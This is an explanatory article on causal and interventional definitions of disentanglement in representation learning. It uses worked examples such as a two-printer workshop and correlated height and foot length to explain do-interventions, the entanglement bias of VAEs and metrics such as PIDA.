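# Causal and interventional definitions of disentanglement

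## What do "disentangled" and "intervention" mean?

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to turn complicated data, such as images, into a short list of numbers, each standing for one property of whatever produced the data. A photograph of a red cube, for example, depends on the cube's colour, shape, size and position, and on the light. Repainting the cube would change thousands of pixels in the photograph, but only the number for colour in a disentangled representation. In their survey *Disentangled Representation Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trace the usual wording of this aim to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors: each learned variable should be sensitive to changes in one underlying factor and relatively insensitive to changes in the others.

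That wording leaves open what counts as a change. It could mean repainting a cube, or comparing the red objects in a dataset with the blue ones, which could differ in more than colour. Causal definitions use the first meaning and are based on what happens to the learned numbers when someone sets a factor from outside. Factors in real data are often correlated, and this approach seems to make that harmless, but it may only replace one set of assumptions with another.

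### Printed objects

In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) said that the field had no commonly accepted definition of disentanglement, and proposed a causal one. Their running example is a robot that learns several tasks involving 3D-printed objects. The robot needs to know an object's shape and position to grasp it, but not its colour. To point at everything red, it needs colour and position. If each property had its own feature, the robot could build a small model for each task from only the relevant features.

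The factors, G_1 to G_K, are the properties that generate the data. The observation, X, is the camera image, and the mixing function is the unknown function that turns factors into images. An encoder is a learned function that goes the other way, from X to a list of latents, Z_1, Z_2 and so on. A latent that depends on more than one factor is entangled, and the informal goal is one latent for each factor. Suter and colleagues allow more than one latent per factor, because a factor such as an angle may be easier to describe with two latents (its sine and cosine) than with one.

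Colour and shape are separate factors in the sense that someone could change either without changing the other. But the printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours, so the two are correlated in everything the robot's camera records. We would still want the robot to represent them as separate features. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, make the same point about forks and knives, which tend to appear together but which a good representation might still keep separate.

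### Learning latents without labels

Many methods for learning such latents from unlabelled images build on the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder network takes an image x and returns a probability distribution over latents, q(z | x), usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each latent. The decoder network takes a sample z from that distribution and returns a distribution over images, p(x | z). Training adjusts both networks to maximise

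E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from a fixed prior p(z). The prior is generally a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Researchers usually take the mean of q(z | x) as the representation. A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a number β. According to Wang and colleagues, larger values of β encourage more disentangled latents but worsen reconstructions.

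The reconstruction term does not tie a particular latent to a particular factor. Suter and colleagues point out that if the latents are scrambled with any invertible function, the decoder can undo the scrambling and produce the same reconstruction. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more statistically independent latents, infinitely many invertible transformations preserve their joint distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. A disentangled model and a completely entangled one can therefore produce the same distribution of images, so telling them apart using only unlabelled images requires further assumptions about both the model and the data.

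In the simplest case, z_1 and z_2 are independent standard Gaussian variables. Then (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and (z_1 − z_2)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians, and each mixes z_1 and z_2. The theorem covers independent factors, so the difficulty arises even without correlation, and Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors. They thought the task could still be feasible in practice, because real data may have structure that well-chosen assumptions can exploit. Interventions are one possible source of the missing information.

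### Seeing a colour and setting a colour

To define an intervention one needs a model of what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces such models to the statistics of the 1920s and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright. The version in common use in machine learning is the structural causal model, on which the computer scientist Judea Pearl built a general theory of causation; Pearl (2010), in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, summarises it. The model gives each variable an equation of the form

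variable := f(its direct causes, its own noise),

where the noise terms are independent of one another. The sign := marks a direction. The right-hand side produces the left, and not the reverse.

Take a workshop with two printers and some invented numbers. Each printer makes half of the objects. Printer A holds only red filament and prints cubes and spheres equally often. Printer B uses red and blue filament equally often but can print only cubes. The equations are:

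- printer := A or B, by a fair coin toss
- colour := red if the printer is A, otherwise red or blue by a second toss
- shape := cube if the printer is B, otherwise cube or sphere by a third toss
- image := g(colour, shape, camera noise)

The printer appears in the equations for both shape and colour, but neither shape nor colour appears in the other's equation. The printer is a confounder, a common cause that makes two factors correlated although neither affects the other. Half of all objects are red cubes, a quarter are red spheres, a quarter are blue cubes, and none are blue spheres.

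The intervention do(colour = blue) replaces the equation for colour with "colour := blue" and leaves the other equations alone. *Causality, mediation and time* describes Pearl's idea as removing the arrow that points to the variable in a causal diagram and changing nothing else. In the workshop, the intervention is to fill both printers with blue filament. Printer A still makes half of the objects, and half of its objects are still spheres.

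| Colour | Share of all objects | Spheres among objects observed in this colour: p(sphere ∣ colour) | Spheres after setting this colour: p(sphere ∣ do(colour)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Blue | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The middle figures differ from each other because colour is evidence about which printer made the object. Printer A made two thirds of the red objects, and half of its output is spheres, so one third of red objects are spheres. Only printer B makes blue objects, and it makes no spheres, so no blue objects are spheres. When someone imposes the colour, it is not evidence about the printer, and the share of spheres stays at its overall value of one quarter. Schölkopf and colleagues give a shorter example, in which open umbrellas suggest that it is raining but closing them does not stop the rain.

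The difference matters when judging a latent. Suppose an encoder has a perfect shape latent, equal to 1 for spheres and 0 for cubes whatever their colour. Its average is 1/3 over the red objects in the dataset and 0 over the blue ones, so comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that colour affects the latent. Under do(colour), its average is 1/4 for either colour. Suter and colleagues use the do-notation because, when one conditions on a colour, any shift in the encoding may come from a change of shape.

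Setting a variable to a constant is an example of a perfect, or hard, intervention, which removes all influence of the variable's usual causes. A soft intervention only changes how the variable depends on them. If the workshop restocked printer B so that nine in ten of its cubes came out blue, colour would have a new equation but would still depend on the printer.

### What the data cannot settle

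The workshop can calculate the red entry in the last column of the table without refilling the machines, provided it has noted which printer made each object. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives the standard adjustment for cases where all the direct causes of the variable being set are recorded. One calculates the probability separately for each value of those causes, then averages the results, weighting each value by how often it occurs overall. For red, the share of spheres is 1/2 among printer A's red objects and 0 among printer B's. Each printer has a weight of 1/2, so the average is 1/4, which matches the table.

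The method fails for blue because it requires the share of spheres among printer A's blue objects, and printer A has never made a blue object. Positivity is the assumption that every relevant combination of values has a non-zero chance of occurring. The printer example, in which some shapes exist only in some colours, violates it. The question for blue can be answered only with an actual intervention or the knowledge that colour has no effect on shape.

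That knowledge is not in the data either. Suppose a different workshop has a single printer, whose operator loads a filament and then chooses a shape based on its colour. She loads red three times out of four. With blue she always prints a cube, and with red she prints a sphere one time in three. The proportions of red cubes, red spheres and blue cubes match those of the first workshop. But here colour is a cause of shape, so if someone forces her to use blue, there will be no spheres. Schölkopf and colleagues give the similar example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both, and observations of the two quantities alone cannot distinguish these explanations. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* contains a general theorem that observational data virtually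 always underdetermine the answers to questions about interventions.

Suter and colleagues therefore include the causal knowledge in their definition. They call a data-generating process disentangled when its factors may share confounders but do not cause one another. The two-printer workshop meets this definition, but the single-printer one does not. They prove that p(g_i | do(g_j)) = p(g_i) in a disentangled process, so setting one factor never changes the distribution of another, even when observing the first would.

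This condition is restrictive. Wang and colleagues describe a scene from later work in which a lamp shines on a pendulum. The lamp's position and the pendulum's angle determine the shadow's position and length. Pushing the pendulum moves the shadow, so a shadow latent that did not change would be wrong. Some researchers have therefore dropped the condition and let factors cause each other.

### Where the causal view came from

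The idea of changing one part of a causal system while leaving the rest alone predates its use in representation learning. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) worked it out for the smallest possible system, one cause and one effect with no hidden confounder. They assumed that the mechanism, meaning the distribution of the effect given the cause, contains no information about the distribution of the cause. A change in one therefore gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In their example, gene splicing, the basic machinery may be much the same across species even though the genetic sequences it processes differ.

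By 2021 this had become a principle for systems of any size, under the name independent causal mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate it with weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the expected temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same in both. When the joint distribution is factorised into p(altitude) and p(temperature | altitude), the second factor therefore carries over from one country to the other. In the reverse factorisation, into p(temperature) and p(altitude | temperature), both factors change. They call the first factorisation disentangled and the second entangled.

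Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, even though their mechanisms are independent. Independent mechanisms are compatible with almost any correlation between the variables, which makes the principle attractive for data like the robot's. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that most earlier work on disentanglement had looked only at the special case in which the factors share no causes and do not cause one another, so that they are statistically independent too.

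Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting, supplied a more practical version. Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, suggested that an agent could find factors by working out what it can control. For each factor there should be a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that modifies that factor and no other. Thomas, Pondard and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Factors*, developed the proposal a few months later. Both papers train an autoencoder together with one policy per latent, and reward each policy for its selectivity:

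selectivity of latent k = expected value of |change in latent k| / (sum of |changes| in all latents).

An action scores 1 if it moves only latent k, and 0.75 if it moves latent k by 3 units and the other latents by a combined 1 unit. The reward also trains the encoder, so the latents and policies adjust to each other.

In the basic test, an agent moved a small square up, down, left or right on a 12-by-12-pixel grid. With the selectivity reward, two of the four latents came to track the square's horizontal position and two its vertical position, though the system never had access to the coordinates. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the images properly but did not recover the coordinates. Thomas and colleagues still recovered them when the environment ignored or randomised up to half of the agent's actions. In a version with two movable handwritten digits, the selectivity reward recovered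 both positions without a reconstruction term.

These are toy worlds, and this form of the method requires a small, fixed list of factors. Bengio and colleagues already noted a problem with scenes where the number and type of objects vary, because "latent 3" then has no fixed object to refer to. An agent also learns only about what its actions can affect, so a robot that can push printed objects around but has no paint will not discover colour this way. Suter and colleagues cite both lines of work as forerunners and describe their own setting as broader, because it covers any causal process, with or without an agent acting on it.

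## Why do correlated factors defeat statistical independence as a test?

Interventions take effort and are impossible for many datasets. An easier test of disentanglement is to encode a dataset and check whether the latents are statistically independent. Some variants of the VAE, such as FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE, also train for independence by adding a penalty that grows with the dependence between latents. If the factors are independent, passing this test is a reasonable necessary condition for disentanglement, since latents that each copy one factor will be independent too. But Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) object in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* that standard methods conflate disentangled latents with independent ones, two goals that conflict when the factors are correlated.

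*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) illustrates this with photographs of people. Tall people tend to have long feet, yet it is easy to imagine someone's feet growing while their height stays the same. *Stature estimation from footprint measurements in Bangladeshi adults* (Asadujjaman, Rashid et al., 2020) reports that the correlation between height and right footprint length was 0.55 among men, 0.51 among women and 0.79 in the two groups together. Sex is a confounder here, because the men were taller and had longer feet. A review of seven such studies, *Forensic stature estimation* (García-Mora, Regife-Fernández et al., 2025), reports coefficients mostly between about 0.6 and 0.88.

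### Two factors with correlation 0.8

Suppose foot length G_1 and height G_2, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.8. Their sum has variance 3.6 and their difference 0.4. The sum and difference are uncorrelated and, because they are jointly Gaussian, independent. Dividing each by its standard deviation (1.897 and 0.632) gives two independent standard Gaussian latents, exactly matching the usual VAE prior. The table compares these latents with two other choices.

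| Latents | Correlation between latents | Change when only foot length rises by 1 | Change when only height rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G_1 and G_2 | 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| (G_1 + G_2)/1.897 and (G_1 − G_2)/0.632 | 0 | 0.53 and 1.58 | 0.53 and −1.58 |
| G_1 and (G_2 − 0.8 G_1)/0.6 | 0 | 1 and −1.33 | 0 and 1.67 |

The first pair of latents is perfectly disentangled but fails the independence test. The second pair passes, even though each of its latents responds to both factors. In the third pair, one latent encodes foot length and the other encodes height relative to the height predicted from foot length, so the latter changes when either factor changes.

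Applying an invertible function to each factor separately cannot make the first pair, G_1 and G_2, independent. If the transformed factors were independent, undoing the functions would leave G_1 and G_2 independent, which they are not. Their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 nats, and these transformations do not change it.

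### Why a good fit requires entanglement

Träuble and colleagues stated this as a general proposition. They call latents disentangled when each depends on exactly one factor, in any order. Suppose that a model's fixed prior makes its latents independent, that the true factors are dependent, and that some smooth map with a smooth inverse turns the factors into variables distributed like the prior. Then the model can match the true data distribution if and only if its latents are entangled.

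The proof treats the decoder as two steps. One turns latents into factors, and the other is the true mixing process, which turns factors into images. By drawing latents from its prior, the model therefore implies a distribution over factors, p_θ(g), which may differ from the true one, p*(g). The mismatch in images then equals the mismatch in factors:

KL(p*(x) ‖ p_θ(x)) = KL(p*(g) ‖ p_θ(g)).

In a disentangled model, each factor is a function of one latent. The latents are independent, so the generated factors are too. The true factors are dependent, so the right-hand side is above zero and the model cannot fit them perfectly. An entangled model can reduce the mismatch to zero by using the map whose existence the proposition assumes.

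A disentangled model of foot size and height comes closest to the data when it matches each factor's own distribution and ignores the correlation. The mismatch is then the mutual information between the two factors, 0.51 nats per image. Such a model would generate tall people with small feet (height 1.5 standard deviations above average, feet 1.5 below) nearly 5,000 times as often as they occur.

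Locatello and colleagues proved that when the factors are independent, entangled models can fit the data as well as a disentangled one. When the factors are correlated and the prior is fixed to be independent, a disentangled model fits worse, so training favors entangled models.

The two mismatches are equal only if each image determines its factors. If the photographs cut off everyone's feet, a model could get the correlation wrong without affecting the images. A smooth invertible map also requires continuous factors and as many latents as factors. The result applies only to a fixed prior with independent coordinates. A model with a suitably correlated prior could fit perfectly and be disentangled, although it would fit no better than entangled alternatives. Because VAEs maximise only a lower bound on the likelihood, Träuble and colleagues conclude cautiously that such methods "might have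 a bias *against* disentanglement".

Independence is an unsuitable goal even when the factors are labelled. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol et al., 2021) proves that if two factors share information but their latents are not allowed to share any, at least one latent must lose information about its own factor. In a linear example with noisy observations and a correlation of 0.8, an encoder trained with full labels explained 91.9% of the variance in the factors. Forcing its latents to be independent reduced this to 69.8%.

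Scores for finished representations can have the same flaw. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) point out that a latent that encodes only a banana's shape still carries information about colour, because most bananas are yellow. They built latents that each depended on a single factor and found that several common scores, including FactorVAE's, fell short of their maximum when the factors were highly dependent. They propose testing instead whether a latent carries information about other factors once its own factor is known. A perfect encoder passes this test, but the test is designed so that an imperfect encoder scores higher as the factors become more correlated. This is because a latent that mixes shape and colour is nearly as good as one that encodes shape if the two almost always go together, although an intervention on colour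 would still reveal the mixture.

### 4,260 models

The proposition doesn't settle what trained networks do, because their architecture and training penalties might outweigh the bias. Träuble and colleagues tested this with 4,260 models. They made five training sets, each with one correlated pair of factors, from three image datasets whose factors are independent by design: dSprites (simple flat shapes), Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room) and MPI3D (a robot arm). They varied the strength of the correlation with a parameter σ, the width of the band around the line on which the two factors rise together, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

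For each of 16 settings, the researchers trained six kinds of VAE with six hyperparameter values and five random seeds. This produced 180 unsupervised models per setting and 2,880 in total. To score entanglement, they measured how useful each latent was for predicting each factor and discarded links weaker than a threshold. The score was the highest threshold at which two factors still shared a latent, so higher scores mean more entanglement.

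| Images | Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites | orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D | two joints of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Shapes3D | object colour, object size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
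| Shapes3D | object colour, viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |

Entanglement rises with correlation in every row, but by very different amounts. On Shapes3D, the correlated pair scores well over twice as high as the other pairs. On dSprites and MPI3D, the difference is only 0.04, and the models separated the factors less cleanly to begin with. Weak correlation had little effect on any dataset.

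In the strongly correlated Shapes3D models, one latent typically tracked size and angle increasing together, and another tracked one increasing as the other decreased. These correspond to the sum and difference in the Gaussian example. The models still encoded the information about both factors. The model that Träuble and colleagues examined most closely could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had zero probability in its training data. When plotted against its two latents, the combinations of size and angle formed a regular grid that was rotated relative to the axes.

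Standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend with correlation, partly because they average over all factors and only one pair was correlated. Roth and colleagues later trained more than 20,000 models, some with several correlated pairs. They used a 100-point score of how far each latent predicts only one factor. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's median score was 70.7 with no correlated pairs, 71.6 with one, 55.6 with two and 37.1 with three. Roth and colleagues replaced independence with the weaker requirement that any value of one latent can occur with any value of another.

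Newer methods also avoid relying on independence. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model to find factors that it can validly recombine, and reports a Shapes3D score of 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one to three correlated pairs of factors. That drop is smaller than the variation between its training runs. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines factors by how they act on the observations. Its theory allows correlation but still assumes that each factor can vary freely around any point.

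Mixing can also occur without an independent prior. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a language model's internal activity into interpretable features, have no such prior. *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that they still mix correlated features when they have fewer latents than there are features, because mixing lowers the reconstruction error. In its toy tests, sparse autoencoders with enough latents recovered the true features despite the correlation. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found mixing in a five-feature toy model when it allowed slightly too few latents to be active at once. The mixing had the same sign as the correlation between the features and did not occur without correlation.

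### Labels afterwards, pairs during training

Träuble and colleagues tried two ways to undo the entanglement. In one, they labeled a few images after training, found the two entangled latents, and replaced them with predictions of the two factors. For size and viewing angle at σ = 0.2, linear regression on 100 labels cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 1,000 labels cut it to 0.15, about twice the score of the other pairs, and using 10,000 didn't lower it further.

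Linear regression can fail for factors that have no natural order, such as colour. A small neural network using 1,000 labels reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but reduced the score for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. Its labelled images came from a set in which the factors were independent, so they supplied information that the training data lacked.

The other remedy, which worked better, was to train the model on pairs of images that differed in one randomly chosen factor, without labels for which factor differed. The algorithm, Ada-GVAE, compares the encoder's outputs for the two images to estimate which latents they share, then makes those latents equal by averaging them. Across 360 models trained on the Shapes3D variants, disentanglement was much better and often perfect, whatever the strength of the correlation.

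These pairs preserved the correlation. When one of the two correlated factors changed, its new value was drawn from its usual distribution given the other, so the change was typically small. Results were similar for a further 1,020 models that used pairs from simulated interventions, where the correlation came from a confounder in some cases and from one factor causing the other in the rest. Pairs in which one factor changed while the others stayed fixed were apparently enough. But the experimenters could build such pairs only because they controlled every factor. Träuble and colleagues suggest neighbouring video frames as a natural source, and acknowledge that it may be impossible to intervene on attributes such as a person's sex or race.

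### Should the latents absorb the correlation?

Entangled latents can be useful, although the argument so far treats them as a fault. If foot size and height are always correlated, a single latent for size summarizes both compactly, and a model that has learned the correlation can generate realistic new people. It can also make better guesses from poor data, such as using a clear view of someone's feet to estimate their height when it is hard to judge directly.

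Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for representing correlated factors separately. The correlation may change when the model is applied to people of another age or sex. Users may want to alter one factor alone, or generate combinations absent from the training data. And if one of the factors is a protected attribute, a decision based on the other may become unfair. In their experiments, a measure of unfairness between the two correlated factors rose with the strength of the correlation.

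In Funke and colleagues' linear example, the encoder that explained 91.9% of the variance in correlated data did so partly by using the correlation to compensate for noise. It explained 87.6% when the correlation was absent. Another encoder, trained to make its latents independent only once either factor was known, explained 90.9% in both cases. That was one percentage point less than the first encoder on correlated data, but 3.3 points more on uncorrelated data.

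The harm can appear even without a change in the data. In a set of celebrity photographs chosen so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not, an ordinary classifier misclassified 49% of the unsmiling men, while the version with conditional independence misclassified 25%. But Funke and colleagues note that their approach requires knowing in advance which correlations a model should ignore.

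## What does it mean for a latent to respond only to its own factor?

Suter and colleagues need two definitions to answer this, one for the process that generates the data and one for the encoder. The two are easy to confuse because people call both properties "disentanglement".

### The process, equation by equation

A disentangled causal process has a structural causal model of this form:

- C := N_c
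- G_i := f_i(the confounders that affect G_i, N_i), for each factor i from 1 to K
- X := g(G_1, …, G_K, N_x)

The first line samples the confounders, C, of which there can be several. The second generates each factor from some of the confounders and noise of its own. The third is the mixing function, with measurement noise. In the two-printer workshop, C is the printer, the factors are colour and shape, and X is the image.

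The definition restricts the model mostly by leaving variables out of the right-hand sides of its equations. No factor appears in another factor's equation, so none affects another. The factors may be correlated through shared confounders, but they are independent once those confounders are known. The confounders do not appear in the equation for X, so the printer affects the image only through colour and shape. If printer A left a scratch on everything it made, the scratch would have to count as another factor.

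Suter and colleagues derive a useful consequence for calculating interventions from ordinary data. The standard adjustment needs a record of which printer made each object. In a disentangled process the other factors can replace that record, because they form what statisticians call a valid adjustment set:

p(x | do(g_j)) = Σ p(x | g_j, g_−j) p(g_−j).

Here g_−j stands for the values of all factors except G_j, and the sum runs over their possible combinations. To predict the images after do(colour = red), one averages the images of red cubes and red spheres with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the overall shares of cubes and spheres. Averaging the images of the red objects in the dataset would give weights of 2/3 and 1/3 instead.

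The formula works because the misleading part of the association between colour and image runs from colour back to the printer, then forward through shape, and holding shape fixed blocks that route. It also requires that colour have no effect on shape. In the single-printer workshop, where colour affects shape, the formula would again give spheres a weight of 1/4, but the correct weight after do(colour = red) is 1/3. The formula still needs positivity too, since do(colour = blue) requires images of blue spheres.

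### Post-interventional disagreement

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) distinguishes disentanglement of variables from disentanglement of representations. The first does not involve an encoder, so the two-printer workshop has it even if the camera feeds an encoder that scrambles everything.

For the second property, Suter and colleagues define the post-interventional disagreement, or PIDA. For a latent Z_j and the factor G_i that it supposedly represents, it is

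PIDA = d( E[Z_j | do(G_i = g_i)], E[Z_j | do(G_i = g_i, G_−i = g_−i)] ),

where d is a distance, such as the absolute difference. The first term is the latent's average when someone sets its own factor and lets the others vary as usual. The second is its average when the same person also sets the other factors to chosen values. The encoder is the same in both terms. The interventions change the objects, which changes the images, and the encoder processes those images in the normal way.

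Suppose a shape latent equals 1 for spheres and 0 for cubes, but the encoder adds 0.4 whenever the object is blue. After do(shape = cube), a quarter of the objects are still blue, so the latent averages 0.1. Setting the colour as well gives 0 for red cubes and 0.4 for blue ones, which differ from that average by 0.1 and 0.3. The interventional robustness score combines such differences into one number.

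Because PIDA compares averages, it misses some kinds of dependence. A latent that became noisier in dim light while keeping the same average would have zero disagreement. Marconato and colleagues detect such dependence by comparing the latent's whole distribution before and after the change.

### What zero disagreement proves

Assume that neither the camera nor the encoder adds noise. The latent is then a fixed function of the factors, Z_j = h(g_i, g_−i), where h is the mixing function followed by the encoder. When someone sets every factor, nothing is left to vary, so the second average in PIDA is simply h(g_i, g_−i). The first is an average over the other factors, so it depends only on g_i. Call it m(g_i). If the disagreement is zero for every value of G_i and every setting of the other factors, then

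h(g_i, g_−i) = m(g_i) for all g_i and g_−i.

The other factors do not appear on the right-hand side, so Z_j depends only on its own factor. Conversely, if h does not depend on the other factors, both averages equal h and the disagreement is zero.

The proof doesn't use the absence of causal links between factors. Estimating PIDA from observational data with the formula above requires that condition, but PIDA still makes sense without it. The proof does rely on the words "every setting", which include blue spheres. If an experimenter checks only the combinations that the workshop produces, the conclusion covers only those combinations.

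A latent that always equals 7 has zero disagreement for every factor. Zero disagreement shows that nothing else affects the latent, but its own factor may not affect it either, so informativeness has to be a separate condition. Marconato and colleagues point out that the function m can also merge different values of the factor, or shuffle them so thoroughly that nobody could recognise the factor from the latent. Because they study whether people can understand a latent, they also require that its average always rises or always falls as the factor increases. For other purposes, it may be enough that m is invertible.

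### A switch that causes brightness

"Changing another factor does not affect the latent" has two readings, which differ in what happens to the latent's own factor:

- **No total effect:** p(Z_j | do(g_k)) = p(Z_j) for every other factor G_k.
- **No effect with the own factor held fixed:** p(Z_j | do(g_i, g_k)) = p(Z_j | do(g_i)) for every other factor G_k, or group of other factors.

Suter and colleagues describe their aim informally in the first way, but PIDA measures the second. The difference is plain when one factor causes another. Suppose that photographs show a wall and a light switch, and that the wall's brightness follows the equation

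brightness := 80 × switch + daylight,

where the switch is 1 when on and 0 when off, and daylight varies around an average of 10. The two factors are switch and brightness. The table compares a latent that copies brightness exactly with one that equals brightness minus 80 times the switch.

| Intervention | Average of latent "brightness" | Average of latent "brightness − 80 × switch" |
|---|---|---|
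| Switch off | 10 | 10 |
| Switch on | 90 | 10 |
| Brightness held at 50, switch off | 50 | 50 |
| Brightness held at 50, switch on | 50 | −30 |

The perfect brightness latent fails the first reading, because turning on the light makes the wall brighter and the latent correctly changes with it. It passes the second reading, because flipping the switch doesn't change the latent if someone holds the brightness fixed by other means, such as changing the bulb. The other latent fails the second reading. It passes the first with respect to the switch, even though the encoder has to combine two factors to compute it.

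If the factors had instead been switch and daylight, with brightness a result of the two, the second latent would have been a perfect copy of daylight. Whether a latent is entangled therefore depends on which variables someone lists as factors.

In a disentangled process, a latent that depends only on its own factor satisfies both readings, because setting another factor doesn't change the distribution of the latent's own factor. But the first reading can also accept a latent that depends on other factors. Suppose half of the objects are white and half black, and a latent meant to encode colour equals 1 for white cubes and black spheres and 0 for the rest. The latent equals 1 half of the time whether we make every object a cube or every object a sphere. Setting the shape therefore doesn't change the latent's distribution, so the latent satisfies the first reading, but it fails the second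 because changing a white cube into a white sphere changes the latent from 1 to 0.

Marconato and colleagues argue for the second reading with the example of a piece of metal whose temperature affects its colour. Someone who knows that hot metal glows would expect the colour latent to change when the metal is heated. Changing only the colour should not change the temperature latent. If someone sets both factors, each latent should depend only on its own factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that a suitably aligned representation behaves this way without any causal links between its latents, because the links between the factors already produce the right changes.

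The second reading is harder to test, though. An experimenter can hold a wall's brightness fixed by changing the bulb, but no ordinary equipment can keep a pendulum's shadow still while the pendulum swings. The experimenter would have to edit the images, and an encoder may behave unpredictably on physically impossible scenes that were not in its training data.

### Intervening on the latents

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, start from Suter and colleagues' causal model but put the latents where the factors were. Confounders affect the latents, and the latents generate the data. A representation is disentangled if

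P(Z_j | do(Z_−j = z_−j)) = P(Z_j)

for every latent Z_j and every setting z_−j of the other latents. The latents may be correlated, but none may affect another.

This merges the property of the world with the property of the encoder and follows the first reading. Latents that copied the switch and the brightness perfectly would fail, because the switch affects the brightness. Wang and Jordan's example is a set of animal photographs in which the animal being a rabbit affects whether the background can be the sea. They call these two features entangled, although an encoder could have a separate, accurate latent for each. Both latents would have zero PIDA.

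The condition also compares the latents only with each other. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors have equal variance, and the latents are their sum and difference. One can describe the images as generated by these two latents, and setting one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged, so the condition holds even though each latent mixes both factors. To single out a particular representation, Wang and Jordan therefore need further assumptions, about the range of values the latents can take.

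It's also less obvious what an intervention on a latent is, since an encoder computes latents from pixels and nobody can set them directly. For a latent that detects grass, Wang and Jordan describe the intervention as changing the pixels so that grass is present. They acknowledge that observational data generally can't reveal the effect of such interventions when the confounder is unobserved, so in practice they test for independent support, a consequence of their definition that is visible in the data.

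### Redrawing instead of setting

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, replaced interventions with conditional sampling and split disentanglement into two parts. For an encoder, the parts are:

- **Consistency:** hold a factor fixed, draw the other factors twice from their distribution given its value, and encode both images. The factor's own latent must be the same each time.
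- **Restrictiveness:** hold the other factors fixed and draw this factor twice from its distribution given theirs. The other latents must be the same each time.

In both cases the expected squared difference between the two encodings must be zero. Shu and colleagues define the same two properties for a generator, a network that turns latents into images. They hold some latents fixed, redraw the others, and use an ideal encoder to measure the true factors in the generated images.

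Two generators show that neither consistency nor restrictiveness implies the other. If size = z_1 and colour = z_1 + z_2, then z_1 is consistent with size, because fixing z_1 fixes the size. It is not restricted to size, because changing it also changes the colour. If size = z_1 + z_2 and colour = z_2, then z_1 is restricted to size, because changing it affects only the size. It is not consistent with size, because the size still varies with z_2 when z_1 is fixed. Both generators are invertible, so neither loses information.

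If colour and shape are the only factors, consistency of the shape latent means that changing the colour does not move it. Colour is then restricted to its own latent, so the two conditions are equivalent. Shu and colleagues prove a general version, which implies that if every latent is consistent with its factor, every latent is also restricted. It is therefore enough to check one of the two properties for all the factors.

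They also measured both properties in 864 models trained on Shapes3D. Training targeted only one property of one factor at a time, but models that scored well on consistency usually scored well on restrictiveness too. Since the theory does not predict this correlation, Shu and colleagues attribute it to built-in tendencies of the models. They suspect the correlation led other researchers to believe that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it, when labels guarantee only consistency.

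Correlated factors do not invalidate the consistency test, because a latent that depends only on its own factor stays the same whatever distribution the others come from. The test is also easier to run than an intervention, because it needs pairs of images that share a factor but not the factor's value. To rule out uninformative latents, Shu and colleagues require the generator to reproduce the distribution of the data and assume that each image determines its factors. A latent that encoded someone's age group instead of their exact age would then be ruled out.

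But redrawing from the data cannot produce a combination that is absent from the data. Consider a latent that equals 0 for cubes, 1 for red spheres and 1.4 for blue spheres. In the two-printer workshop, every sphere is red, so redrawing a sphere's colour changes nothing, and the latent passes the consistency test however much data the workshop provides. Under interventions, a sphere's latent averages 1.1 when its colour follows the distribution across all objects, and is 1.4 when someone makes the sphere blue, so PIDA is 0.3.

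### Changing the inside of a generator

In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) start from a transformation of images, such as changing someone's hair colour, and look for the part of a trained generator that carries it out. They do not compare latents with a list of true factors. The transformation is extrinsically disentangled if it amounts to changing only one of the generator's latent inputs.

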